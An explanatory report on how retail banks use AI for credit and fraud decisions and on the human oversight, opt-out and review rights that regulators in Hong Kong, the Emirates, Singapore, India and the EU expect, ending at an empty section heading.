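# Human Oversight, Opt-Out and Review Rights for AI Decisions in Retail Banking

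## AI decisions in retail banking and the safeguards around them

Retail banks use artificial intelligence to score loan and card applicants, stop payments that look fraudulent, answer customers' questions and help draft advice. An automated decision is any decision about a customer that software produces, with or without a person involved. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no person has a real influence on the outcome. Lawmakers and supervisors worry about both kinds, and most of their remedies put a person in the process or let the customer reach one.

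In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75% of firms said they already used AI. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that firms and consumers will delegate more to AI, letting it recommend an action, start the transaction and carry it out within agreed limits.

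### How a loan application becomes a decision

For example, a person applying for a personal loan of 5,000 euros enters her income, job and debts into a form, alone or with a branch employee. The bank adds a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and repayment. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German lenders by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), lists income, credit history, existing debts and repayment behaviour as the usual inputs. The bank's own model uses all this to estimate the risk that the applicant will default.

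The bank turns a predicted default probability into a decision by choosing a threshold, and that choice is largely commercial. If the bank gains $g$ on a loan that is repaid and loses $l$ on one that defaults, lending is profitable on average when $(1-p)g > pl$, or when the default probability $p$ is below $g/(g+l)$. With a gain of 500 euros and a loss of 4,500, the threshold is 10%, so the bank approves an applicant at 4% and refuses one at 12%. Refusing applicants at 12% makes sense for the bank, even though 88 of every 100 would have repaid if the model is exactly right.

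At many banks, the software passes unclear cases to a person, which is called a referral. German lenders use a traffic-light system in which yellow cases go to a risk analyst. The analyst can use soft information, which is knowledge about the borrower outside the standard data fields, such as the reason for a gap in income. If the analyst departs from the system's recommendation, that is called an override.

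How often a person is involved in a credit decision depends a good deal on the size of the loan. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB)'s notes on meetings with 13 banks, describes AI as a support for human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, which it describes as both "sometimes" and "often" automated. The ECB picked banks that already used AI, and the banks described their own practices, so the notes don't measure practice across the sector.

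The last step is the notice, which gives the applicant a contract or a refusal. A refusal may explain very little, and HIIG found that consumers often have little idea why a credit decision was made. This weakens every safeguard that relies on the customer to act, because someone who does not know that software refused her application, or which data it used, has little to put in a complaint.

### Where else AI decides or shapes a decision

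In fraud detection, a model scores payments as they happen. At the banks in the ECB workshops, the models raised alerts for investigators to follow up. Every bank kept some human involvement, though a person might step in only after a customer complained. A blocked card payment affects the customer immediately, whatever an investigator later concludes. The same banks also use AI against identity fraud. When a bank runs such a check on someone opening an account, a false alarm can prevent an honest applicant from getting one.

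Chatbots and advice tools, by contrast, mostly influence decisions that customers make themselves. The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, lists customer chatbots, targeted marketing and robo-advisers (software that gives investment advice) among the likely uses of generative AI. A borrower who gets a wrong answer about the fee for early repayment may keep a loan she would otherwise have paid off, even though nobody at the bank refused her anything.

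### Predictive models and generative AI

Loan scores and fraud alerts come from predictive models, which output a score or a category. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 workshop banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of splits in the data. The banks also used neural networks for fraud detection. Generative AI produces new content, such as a chatbot's answer or a draft credit memo. None of the 13 banks used it for credit scoring or fraud detection in 2025.

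A predictive model errs by estimating a probability inaccurately. It may estimate an applicant's risk of default at 12% when it is nearer 3%, because her income fell during parental leave and the data do not show that she is back at work. Her repayment record alone could not prove the mistake, since most borrowers with a 12% risk repay. Such errors can be detected across a group of borrowers, for example when a bank lends to 1,000 people with an estimated default risk of 4% and 90 of them default instead of about 40.

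Generative AI goes wrong by making a false or misleading statement, usually called a hallucination. The HKMA's definition also covers realistic-looking output that is incomplete or irrelevant. One case can be enough to show the error. For example, an employee with the list of charges can show in a minute that the chatbot misquoted a fee. But a missing warning is much harder to notice than a wrong number, and the customer has usually read the answer before any employee sees it.

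### The safeguards, by when they act

A single refused application can show how the safeguards differ. A woman applies online for a credit card and is refused because the model estimates her risk of default at 12%, above the 10% threshold. The estimate reflects a drop in her income last year, but she is now back on full pay.

A human in the loop acts before the decision takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this person as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The safeguard has an effect only if the person must approve the output or can change it. In the applicant's case, an employee sees the 12%, asks for a recent payslip and approves the card. The applicant may never learn that the software had recommended a refusal.

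With an opt-out, an applicant tells the bank that she does not want AI to serve her or make decisions about her, and an employee assesses her application from the start instead. This only works if she knows beforehand that the bank uses AI. Opting out does not guarantee a better result, since the employee may apply the same income rule by hand.

Once the bank has refused her the card, she needs a way to challenge that decision. Human intervention means that, at her request, a person with authority to change the decision gets involved. A review channel is a broader term for any route by which she can have the decision looked at again. If the bank only runs her corrected data through the model a second time, she has had a review, which may get her the card, but no human has intervened. The difference matters when reading Hong Kong's rules for generative AI that deals with bank customers, because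 they mention both.

A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but doesn't approve each output. Nobody reviews this applicant's file, but an employee might suspend the model after noticing that refusals of people with a recent fall in income have doubled. That helps later applicants, but it helps her only if the bank reviews past cases.

Such monitoring often relies on samples. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that sampling happens after the harm has occurred and that errors in the unsampled cases can go unnoticed. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for samples to include both positive and negative outcomes and gives 10% of decision logs as an example rate, at which sampling would leave nine in ten refusals unreviewed.

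Banks do not use these labels consistently. The ECB found that some used "human in the loop" to mean only that an employee would explain the credit decision if the customer asked, which is not one of the safeguards above. An employee's sign-off is not always enough for human oversight either. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines under which a decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result. This can happen without anyone intending it. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes how the recommendation becomes the default when caseloads are heavy and disagreeing with the system takes more justification than agreeing.

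### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require human involvement rarely state what the human should accomplish, so nobody can tell whether the requirement worked. They list nine possible roles for the human. Some, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with bank customers. Four of the roles matter most in retail banking.

The most obvious reason for human review is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. This was not a controlled experiment, and the two sets of cases may have differed, but the reviewers seem to have helped a lot. Even so, a bank could not defend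 a 44% error rate.

Preventing unfair treatment is a separate task, because a model can be accurate on its data and still reproduce a bias that society rejects. An employee who reviews one file will seldom notice this bias, but someone who compares refusal rates between groups might. A human on the loop is therefore often better placed to notice it than a human in the loop.

The customer also has an interest in being heard. The strong version of this argument holds that letting software alone decide something important about a person is disrespectful in itself. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that a human reviewer can consider the customer's circumstances and let her contest the result. Under either version, an employee who corrects an error in her file without consulting her has not heard her. She can be heard even if the bank upholds its refusal.

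Finally, someone should be accountable. Holding the employee accountable is fair if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise she becomes what Elish and Hwang, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

### Two ways to misuse a machine's advice

Human oversight assumes that people weigh the AI's output sensibly, but they sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output without enough scrutiny. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the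 interface and whether people must answer for the result. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard an output even when following it would give better results. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) notes that it can persist despite evidence that the algorithm performs better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, concluded that the two tendencies may need separate remedies. They also make override rates hard for a bank to interpret. DLA Piper observes that almost no overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that staff have stopped checking.

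### Why wrongful refusals are hard to see

A wrongful refusal is the rejection of an applicant who met the bank's criteria or who would have repaid. An employee can find the first kind in the file, for instance where someone typed a monthly income into the field for annual income. The second kind leaves no trace, because the bank learns of bad loans from missed payments but has no repayment data for applicants it refused. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it for loan requests, among other cases, in which the decision-maker sees everyone's characteristics but learns the outcome only for the people it accepted.

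Lenders don't observe whether the applicants they reject would have repaid, and these applicants can outnumber the ones they accept. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) uses data on 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169, or about 4%, ended in default. It doesn't know how many of the other 5,780 applicants would have repaid. About 5,000 would have if they had defaulted at three times the rate of accepted applicants, and 2,890 would have if half had defaulted. The bank's records don't show which figure is closer to the truth. *Hidden Tails* (2026) also reports more rejections than loans with known outcomes in the 2012 files of the American online lender LendingClub, with 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 such loans.

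Researchers have tried to estimate statistically how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. One method needs a "shadow variable", a characteristic that helps to predict repayment but had no influence of its own on the bank's decision. Refused applicants' values for this variable would then help to indicate how many of them would have defaulted. An earlier study of the German data, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the current address because it had almost no bearing on acceptance. Bücker now shows that it also had almost no bearing on repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test of relevance where the conventional minimum is 10. Of the 13 characteristics on the bank's scorecard, only the credit bureau score passes, at 16.8, but the bank relied on it heavily in choosing whom to accept. This conflict is to be expected, because a competent lender will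 use characteristics that predict default well. The same search through 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014 also found no usable shadow variable.

A bank could learn whether applicants below its threshold would repay by lending to a random share of them, though it would lose money on the extra defaults. Without such lending, its fairness checks also lack repayment data on rejected applicants. It can still compare approval rates between men and women, which requires no repayment data. But *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a comparison based on the repayment of accepted customers misses any disparity among the rejected. For example, a bank could not tell from its own repayment records whether it turned away creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

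## Hong Kong's rules for generative AI that deals with bank customers

Since August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has asked them to let customers opt out of generative AI "as far as practicable" during the early stage of deployment. A bank that cannot offer an opt-out may offer a review channel instead. The HKMA did not define any of these conditions, so a customer's options depend a good deal on how her bank interprets them.

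### What the 2024 circular asks of banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) set out the rules in a circular to the chief executives of all "authorized institutions", the legal term for Hong Kong's banks and other licensed deposit-takers. (The HKMA shortens the term to "AIs", so "AIs should ensure" is an instruction to banks.) At the time, these banks mostly used generative AI internally, such as in coding tools and chatbots for staff, but the HKMA expected them to use it more with customers. It called for extra safeguards because banks may be unable to explain a complex model's output and the model may hallucinate, and each problem makes the other worse. If nobody can trace how a chatbot arrived at a fee, an employee can only check it by looking it up elsewhere.

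A bank's board and senior management remain accountable for every decision and process that generative AI drives. They should use a suitable committee to consider its effect on customers, and define the scope of each application to prevent other uses. For example, a bank that tested a chatbot on questions about card fees should stop it from recommending funds.

In the early stage of deployment, the bank should also keep a human in the loop, by which the HKMA means that a person retains control in the decision-making process so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. This is looser than requiring a person to approve each output. An employee who reads every chatbot answer before the customer sees it clearly has control. A bank might claim that an employee who chooses the chatbot's topics and reads a sample of its answers each evening also has control, although that is closer to a human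 on the loop.

Banks should also check that outputs do not unfairly disadvantage any group of customers. The HKMA suggests anonymising some categories of data, using data that represent the population fairly, and correcting for bias during validation. Banks should tell customers that they use generative AI, what they use it for and what its limits are.

### The opt-out and its fallback

Under the opt-out clause, a customer should be able to decline generative AI altogether and to request human intervention in a decision it generated. Both are at her discretion, so she does not have to give a reason. But the clause applies only "as far as practicable", so the bank keeps much of the discretion. A bank might call an opt-out impracticable because its software cannot route a customer around the model, or merely because extra staff cost money. The HKMA does not define which reasons are acceptable,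 and its fallback applies whenever a bank cannot offer an opt-out "for some reasons".

A bank that uses the fallback should provide a way for customers to request a review of decisions generated by the AI. This is a weaker safeguard than the opt-out because customers can use it only after the AI has produced its output. It also covers only decisions, while the opt-out covers any use of generative AI, including a chatbot's answer to a question. The HKMA did not specify that a person must carry out the review. It probably had employees in mind, but a bank that ran the case through a second model could argue that it had complied.

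It is also unclear whether a bank that cannot offer an opt-out should still offer human intervention. A bank may be unable to run a service without generative AI but still able to have an employee look at a disputed result. The more natural reading is that the bank should keep offering human intervention in that case, since it is practicable. But a bank could also read the fallback as replacing both the opt-out and human intervention.

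The HKMA accepts other measures that have the same effect as an opt-out, because it expects the technology to change, but it does not specify which effect matters. For example, a chatbot button that transfers the customer to an employee would be enough if the opt-out is meant to let her reach a person. It would not be enough if the opt-out is meant to keep her messages away from the model, which has already processed them by the time she is transferred.

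### The 2019 principles underneath

The opt-out was new in 2024, but the HKMA's circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (5 November 2019) had already asked banks to let customers enquire about AI decisions and request reviews of them. The 2019 principles cover both predictive and generative models and have no time limit. The 2024 circular extends them, so a customer who loses her opt-out when the early stage ends can still ask for a review.

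The 2019 principles also cover explanations, which the 2024 circular does not. On request and "where appropriate", the bank should explain what types of data it uses, and either what factors affect its decisions or how its models affect them. A general answer, such as that income and repayment history both count, would arguably be enough. The wording does not clearly require the bank to tell an applicant that it refused her because her income fell last year.

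Banks owe no such explanation for systems that monitor fraud or money laundering, presumably because criminals could learn from it. If a bank blocks a customer's payment, she can therefore request a review but may not learn what she has to rebut. The exemption could affect more people as these systems spread. In a June circular, the HKMA (2026) noted that more banks were overhauling how they monitor suspicious activity, and announced a workshop on AI agents for this work.

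Under another clause of the 2019 principles, banks should ensure that manual intervention is possible "to mitigate irresponsible lending decisions". Irresponsible lending usually means giving people loans they cannot afford, so the clause may not help an applicant whom the model wrongly refused. She has a better argument under the principle that banks should not unjustifiably deny customers access to basic banking services, though a bank could reply that a credit card is not a basic service.

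Four days before the consumer circular, the HKMA issued general rules on managing AI, the *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). These list a human in the loop as one example of a control, alongside prudent risk limits and quality checks on samples. Banks also needed a way to suspend an AI application promptly and fall back on people or conventional processes. In its 2024 circular, the HKMA went further by expecting banks to keep a human in the loop for generative AI that deals with customers, though only at first.

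### A chatbot, a robo-adviser and a refusal letter

The wording affects each kind of service differently. A customer who asks a chatbot what it would cost to repay her loan early can easily opt out, since most banks already have a telephone line or a branch where she can ask the same question. Keeping a human in the loop is harder. If the chatbot gives 5,000 answers a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time employees, and the customer no longer gets an instant answer. A bank may prefer to have the model draft answers for employees to edit and send.

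If a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong fee, the review channel may not help her, because it covers only decisions and a wrong answer is not obviously a decision. She would have to complain instead, and the 2019 principles ask banks to make complaint handling and redress accessible and fair for AI-based services in general.

The HKMA does not address whether banks may charge customers more or make them wait if they opt out. Suppose a bank's robo-adviser recommends funds for a low fee, while its human advisers charge more. A customer who opts out could be sent to an adviser at the higher fee, or wait three weeks for an appointment. The bank might also declare an opt-out impracticable because it can offer the low fee only without staff, and offer a review instead. She may already own the fund when she asks for a review, and the HKMA sets no deadline for one, so the fund's price may fall further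 while she waits. The bank could also argue that there is nothing to review, because the software only made a recommendation and the customer made the decision herself.

These problems arise only if the robo-adviser uses generative AI. Software that uses a customer's questionnaire answers to choose one of five standard portfolios produces no new content, so the 2019 principles would apply and the opt-out would not. The customer may not be able to tell which kind of robo-adviser she is using.

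The refusal letter is the hardest case. Suppose the bank refuses the earlier applicant, whom a predictive model put at a 12% risk of default because her income fell last year, and a generative model writes the letter explaining why. The letter gives a plausible but wrong reason, that she owes too much on her other cards. She might spend a year paying off those cards and then be refused again, when a payslip would have solved the problem.

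In this case the generative model wrote the reason for the refusal, but a predictive model made the decision. If the applicant opts out, an employee writes the letter, and the refusal stays the same. Her right to human intervention covers only decisions made by generative AI, so for the refusal itself she has to rely on the 2019 review. An employee who checks the letter before it goes out could catch the false reason, but only if the employee can see which factors raised the applicant's score, because the letter looks reasonable without that information.

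The opt-out would apply to the decision if the bank used a generative model to judge the application itself, and if an assessment done inside the bank counts as "customer-facing". The HKMA has not made clear whether it does.

If a customer who was refused a credit card asks for a review and sends in a recent payslip showing that she now meets the bank's criteria, a reviewer who assesses her current eligibility will approve the card, but one who checks only whether the model ran correctly on the original data will uphold the refusal. The HKMA has not told banks which of these checks a reviewer should make, or how senior or independent of the first decision the reviewer must be.

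### When the early stage ends

The HKMA ties both the opt-out and the human in the loop to the early stage of deploying customer-facing applications. It does not say what date, volume of use or error rate would end this stage. The circular also describes the banking sector as a whole as at an early stage with generative AI. If the HKMA meant that stage, the opt-out may not last much longer. An HKMA survey cited by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024) found that 39% of banks had adopted generative AI or planned to. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports 90% for the city's financial firms, up from 75% in 2025. The two surveys covered different groups of firms and both counted plans, so they do not show how many banks have long experience with a customer chatbot.

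It makes more sense to count the early stage separately for each application, because a bank learns little about a robo-adviser's errors from running a chatbot that answers questions about fees. It would also be sensible to restart the early stage when a bank replaces an application's underlying model, though the circular does not require this. If a bank launches a chatbot in January and replaces its model in October, the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not, so the nine months of experience are only partly relevant.

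A time limit on the opt-out is reasonable if the opt-out is a precaution against errors, because the bank can end it after measuring how often the system is wrong and judging whether human checks are still worth their cost. But customers also have an interest in being heard, which better software does not remove. The time limit suggests that the HKMA was thinking mainly of errors.

### Legal force

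The circular is supervisory guidance. Xinmei Shen, who covered it for the *South China Morning Post*, described Hong Kong's guidelines on generative AI as non-binding. The HKMA set out what banks "should" do, named no penalty and gave customers no way to enforce the opt-out themselves. Banks still have good reason to comply, because the HKMA supervises them and can ask what they have done. Hong Kong's data protection law binds banks regardless, and the HKMA reminds them in the circular to follow it.

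The loose wording is partly deliberate. In its High-level Principles, the HKMA explained that overly prescriptive or rigid requirements might inhibit AI development. It also allowed banks to apply the principles in proportion to the risk of each application, and the consumer circulars take the same approach. This can work well between a bank and its supervisor, who can examine a particular chatbot and decide what is practicable. It works less well for a customer, who has no standard for judging her bank's claim that an opt-out is impracticable.

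### What the HKMA added in 2026

In January 2026, Raymond Chan, who had signed the High-level Principles and now heads enforcement at the HKMA, spoke at a conference about AI in fraud controls. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), he said that AI now sometimes makes decisions instead of merely assisting, and that the HKMA will never let a bank blame the machine for problems in its internal controls. Banks therefore answer to the HKMA for these problems, but customers gain no new way to contest a decision.

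The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in the Use of Alternative Data* (2026), a circular of 26 March, goes further on explanations. A bank should be able to explain its decisions to customers, without the qualifier "where appropriate" that weakened the 2019 provision on explanations, and its models should be "highly interpretable". The bank also needs a customer's explicit consent before it collects or uses alternative data, which are information outside ordinary credit reports, such as utility payments, online purchases, social media activity and location. These data can help applicants with little credit history, whom conventional scoring may exclude.

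Consent, like an opt-out, gives the customer a choice before the decision, but only about her data. She can withhold her shopping records and still face a fully automated score based on her credit report. The HKMA does not state whether the bank may reject her for withholding them. This matters most to someone with no credit history, because the bank has little else to judge her by.

The demand for interpretable models is also hard to reconcile with generative AI, because the HKMA's own objection to the technology in 2024 was that it lacked explainability. A bank that wanted a language model to estimate an applicant's risk from her purchases would struggle to meet that demand. The March circular does not ban such a model. It refers banks that combine AI with alternative data to the circulars of 2019 and 2024, so the opt-out was evidently still in force. The HKMA's online register also lists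 the 2024 circular as current.

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA replaced the High-level Principles with new supervisory guidance, which has nine principles grouped under accountability, resilience and trust. According to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*, accountability now requires human oversight throughout the life of an AI system, not only at an early stage. But banks could meet this requirement by having staff monitor the system as a whole, which would not help a customer who wants to avoid the system. The Standard and HK01's *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢* both name only the High-level Principles as replaced, so the consumer circulars of 2019 and 2024 appear to still apply.

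The HKMA has since turned its attention to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026) describes a discussion paper of 2 November in which the HKMA asks banks who should be responsible for what agents do and whether Hong Kong needs a central register of trusted ones. Agents make it harder to keep a human in the loop, because an agent acting as a robo-adviser might compare funds, sell one and buy another before the customer looks at her account. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that Julia Leung, who heads the city's securities regulator, considers human review of every intermediate step unrealistic. Her agency plans guidance that keeps people accountable for the whole process.

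### The sandbox and what banks do in practice

The HKMA also encourages banks to use AI. *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (HKMA, 2025) reports that 75% of surveyed banks have built AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022, and credits the HKMA's own research and training for much of the uptake. Six days before the 2024 circular, the HKMA launched a sandbox with the technology park Cyberport, where banks can test generative AI under controlled conditions with free computing power and feedback from the supervisor. When the first group of banks finished in October 2025, the HKMA (2025) announced that their experience had helped to start Project Noor, an international effort to develop tools for explaining AI.

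In March 2026 four Hong Kong regulators (the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA) opened the generative AI sandbox to securities firms, insurers, pension providers and payment companies. Their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) suggests trials such as assessing borrowers' creditworthiness from financial statements and unstructured data, or running chatbots that draw on a customer's transaction records. Every trial should include safeguards, among which the regulators list bias detection, explainable AI and output monitoring, but not a customer opt-out or a review channel. Acceptance into the sandbox is not an endorsement. The trials are small and usually last six to eight months.

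The regulators also encourage participants to use AI to check the output of other AI. A second model could check all 5,000 of a chatbot's daily answers, which would otherwise take 21 employees. But it may have the same weaknesses as the first model, and it doesn't give the customer a person to talk to.

In the second round, 20 banks tested 27 uses. The Standard reports that wealth-management chatbots scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance. That is a good result, but the score is not an error rate. If one answer in 100 were wrong, a chatbot that gave 5,000 answers a day would give customers 50 wrong ones. The newspaper also reports that a risk-analysis agent cut query times by 95% with full accuracy, and that a fraud check cut the time needed to open an account by about 40%.

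None of this shows whether customers can opt out in practice. There seem to be no public figures on how many have done so, how often banks offer a review channel instead, or how many reviews change the result. Standard Chartered comes closest to describing its practice. It says in etnet's *【ＡＩ】渣打歡迎「ART」框架的推出，建構安全高效的金融生態圈* (2026) that staff with professional judgment make the final review and decision, but it doesn't mention any choice for the customer.

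Both of its trials in the second round of the sandbox tested tools for employees. One helps investigators write reports on suspicious transactions, and the other helps relationship managers understand a customer's finances and offer suitable investment views. If this is typical, many banks may hardly need the opt-out clause, because the 2024 circular covers only customer-facing applications. If a relationship manager reads out an investment idea that a model wrote, the customer has still dealt with a person throughout, and the bank could argue that it does not have to offer her an opt-out or tell her that generative AI was involved.

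## What other bank supervisors require, and why some doubt human checks

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks banks to consider offering an opt-out, which comes close to Hong Kong's approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) concentrates on banks' internal controls, and an Indian committee has made non-binding recommendations. All three call for more human oversight where AI could do more harm, but they differ widely in what a customer can ask for.

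| | Emirates (February 2026) | Singapore (October 2026) | India (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does human oversight rise with risk? | Yes, with full automation only for low-risk processes | Yes, with stricter controls for credit decisions | Yes, for AI that acts autonomously |
| Can the customer opt out? | Banks should consider it for high-impact decisions | Press accounts mention no opt-out | No separate recommendation |
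| Can she ask for a review? | Yes, by a person | Press accounts mention no review, but voluntary principles of 2018 include one | The committee recommends accessible recourse |
| Must the bank disclose its use of AI? | Yes, in Arabic and English | The 2025 draft asked for more transparency where decisions affect customers significantly | The committee recommends disclosure in annual reports |
| Does the text bind banks? | No | No, though MAS expects banks to follow it | No |

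### The Emirates: an opt-out to consider

The CBUAE (2026) applies its guidance note to every financial institution it licenses. The note is not legally binding, but the law firm Hadef & Partners expects supervisors to raise it when they assess a bank (*AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026*, 2026).

Frederik Bisbjerg, in a paper for insurers, quotes the definition of a "high-impact decision" as a determination using AI that "materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services", such as one on a loan application. The note covers predictive models as well as generative ones, so it would cover the applicant refused a credit card by a predictive model, whereas Hong Kong's opt-out would not. A chatbot's wrong answer about a fee is probably not a high-impact decision, because it doesn't determine anyone's access to a financial product or service.

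Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, another law firm's account, describes the guidance's three levels of oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop, and "human out of the loop", where the AI runs without direct human involvement. The CBUAE accepts the third only for low-risk, non-material processes.

It is less clear whether a person must approve every loan. Hadef & Partners think the CBUAE is unlikely to accept fully automated credit decisions "without the possibility of human intervention". On that reading, a bank could let software refuse applicants on its own, provided that an employee monitored the system and customers could get a person to review their cases.

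Accounts of the CBUAE's opt-out differ. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026) reports that alternatives "should be available" to customers who do not want an AI decision. Pinsent Masons describe an opt-out that banks should consider where appropriate, and Al Tamimi & Company's *AI in Insurance* (2026) adds that firms may weigh customer risk, fairness and operational feasibility. Banks probably only have to consider an opt-out, since two law firms independently chose that word. On that reading, a bank that considered an opt-out, found it too expensive and recorded why would have done what the CBUAE asked. Hong Kong's wording is stronger, since banks there should offer the opt-out unless it is impracticable.

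The right to a review is firmer in the Emirates than in Hong Kong. Emirati bank customers can request human review whether or not the bank offers an opt-out, and they can also challenge a decision and correct inaccurate data. Hong Kong's fallback does not specify that a person must do the review. For a refused applicant whose income figure is out of date, the right to challenge the decision and correct the data may be more useful than an opt-out.

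Banks should tell customers when they are dealing with AI and explain the logic behind decisions it assisted, so that customers know there is something to challenge. The CBUAE also expects banks to test for bias at least once a year and after any material change to a model.

### Singapore: controls inside the bank

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on governance and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. Human oversight is one of these later controls, so banks have two years from the date of issue to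 arrange it.

A bank must first list its uses of AI and assess how much harm each could do. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as a ban on typing in client information, are enough when the AI's poor performance is unlikely to have a material effect. MAS's examples of such uses include proofreading e-mails and summarising internal meeting notes. Credit decisions need closer scrutiny, and MAS singles them out as a use in which bias may unfairly deny people a product.

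The 2025 draft covered human reviewers in unusual detail and, unlike most rules on human oversight, acknowledged that they may fail. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* describes an expectation that banks document interventions and that human oversight account for automation bias and "decision fatigue", the decline in judgment after many decisions in a row. A bank could meet this by limiting how many files an employee reviews in a day, or by adding files with known errors to see whether they find them.

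The guidelines seem to give customers much less. The Straits Times and The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* both describe duties of boards, managers and staff, and neither mentions an opt-out or a review at the customer's request. In separate voluntary principles published in 2018, MAS does ask firms to provide a channel for appeals and reviews. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reported that the draft guidelines set higher transparency standards for AI decisions that significantly affect customers.

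Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can count it against a bank when judging how well the bank manages risk. Banks remain accountable for AI they buy from others. If a bank cannot reduce the risk of such a tool to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the tool.

### India: recommendations without rules

The Reserve Bank of India's main text on AI is a framework written by a committee that the central bank set up in December 2024, according to its press release, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework*. An Indian bank that ignores the report breaks no rule, unless the Reserve Bank turns the recommendations into directions. The National therefore overstates the text's status when it lists the Reserve Bank among the central banks that have issued guidelines on AI.

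The Reserve Bank of India (2025) published the committee's report in August. The committee organised it around seven principles, including "People First", which GS Times' *Framework for the Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI)* summarises as prioritising human interests and keeping humans in the loop. The committee recommends human oversight of AI that acts autonomously in financial decisions, especially in medium-risk and high-risk uses. It also recommends that each bank's board approve a consumer protection framework with accessible recourse. Another of its recommendations is disclosure in annual reports, which informs investors and researchers but does not tell an applicant that software turned her down.

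Under the committee's more distinctive proposal, on liability, banks would remain liable for customers' losses, but supervisors would treat a first or isolated failure leniently if the bank had taken precautions such as audits and incident reporting. This leniency gives banks a reason to report failures instead of hiding them, but it also weakens the threat of punishment, which is part of how any system holds firms accountable.

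### The European Banking Authority: check along the way

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, favours human checks at several stages. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* in May 2026 that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She said these checks should happen at numerous points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. But her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in identity checks and fraud detection, as long as banks keep "some minimum level of human on the loop".

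These interview remarks create no new duties, although EU law separately regulates solely automated decisions and high-risk AI. They came as banks were announcing job cuts. HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would shrink its middle and back offices. Nordea, which plans to cut up to 1,500, said it maintains appropriate human oversight in critical processes. A supervisor could test such an assurance by asking how many files each remaining reviewer handles.

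Checking each step of an automated process can catch more errors than a single check at the end. Suppose a loan application passes through five automated steps. One tool reads the payslip, another works out annual income, a third estimates the risk of default, a fourth applies the threshold and a fifth writes the letter. If each step goes wrong in 2% of cases, independently of the others, about 9.6% of applications contain at least one error. If a reviewer at the end catches half of these, because everything in the finished file looks consistent, 4.8% still contain an error. If people instead check each step as it happens and catch four errors in five, which is plausible when they only have to compare a payslip with a number, the figure falls to about 2%.

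Those percentages are invented, and the gain depends on the intermediate checks being easier than the final one. This is likely for the payslip but doubtful for the risk estimate, which an employee cannot verify by looking at a document.

### The argument for accountability first

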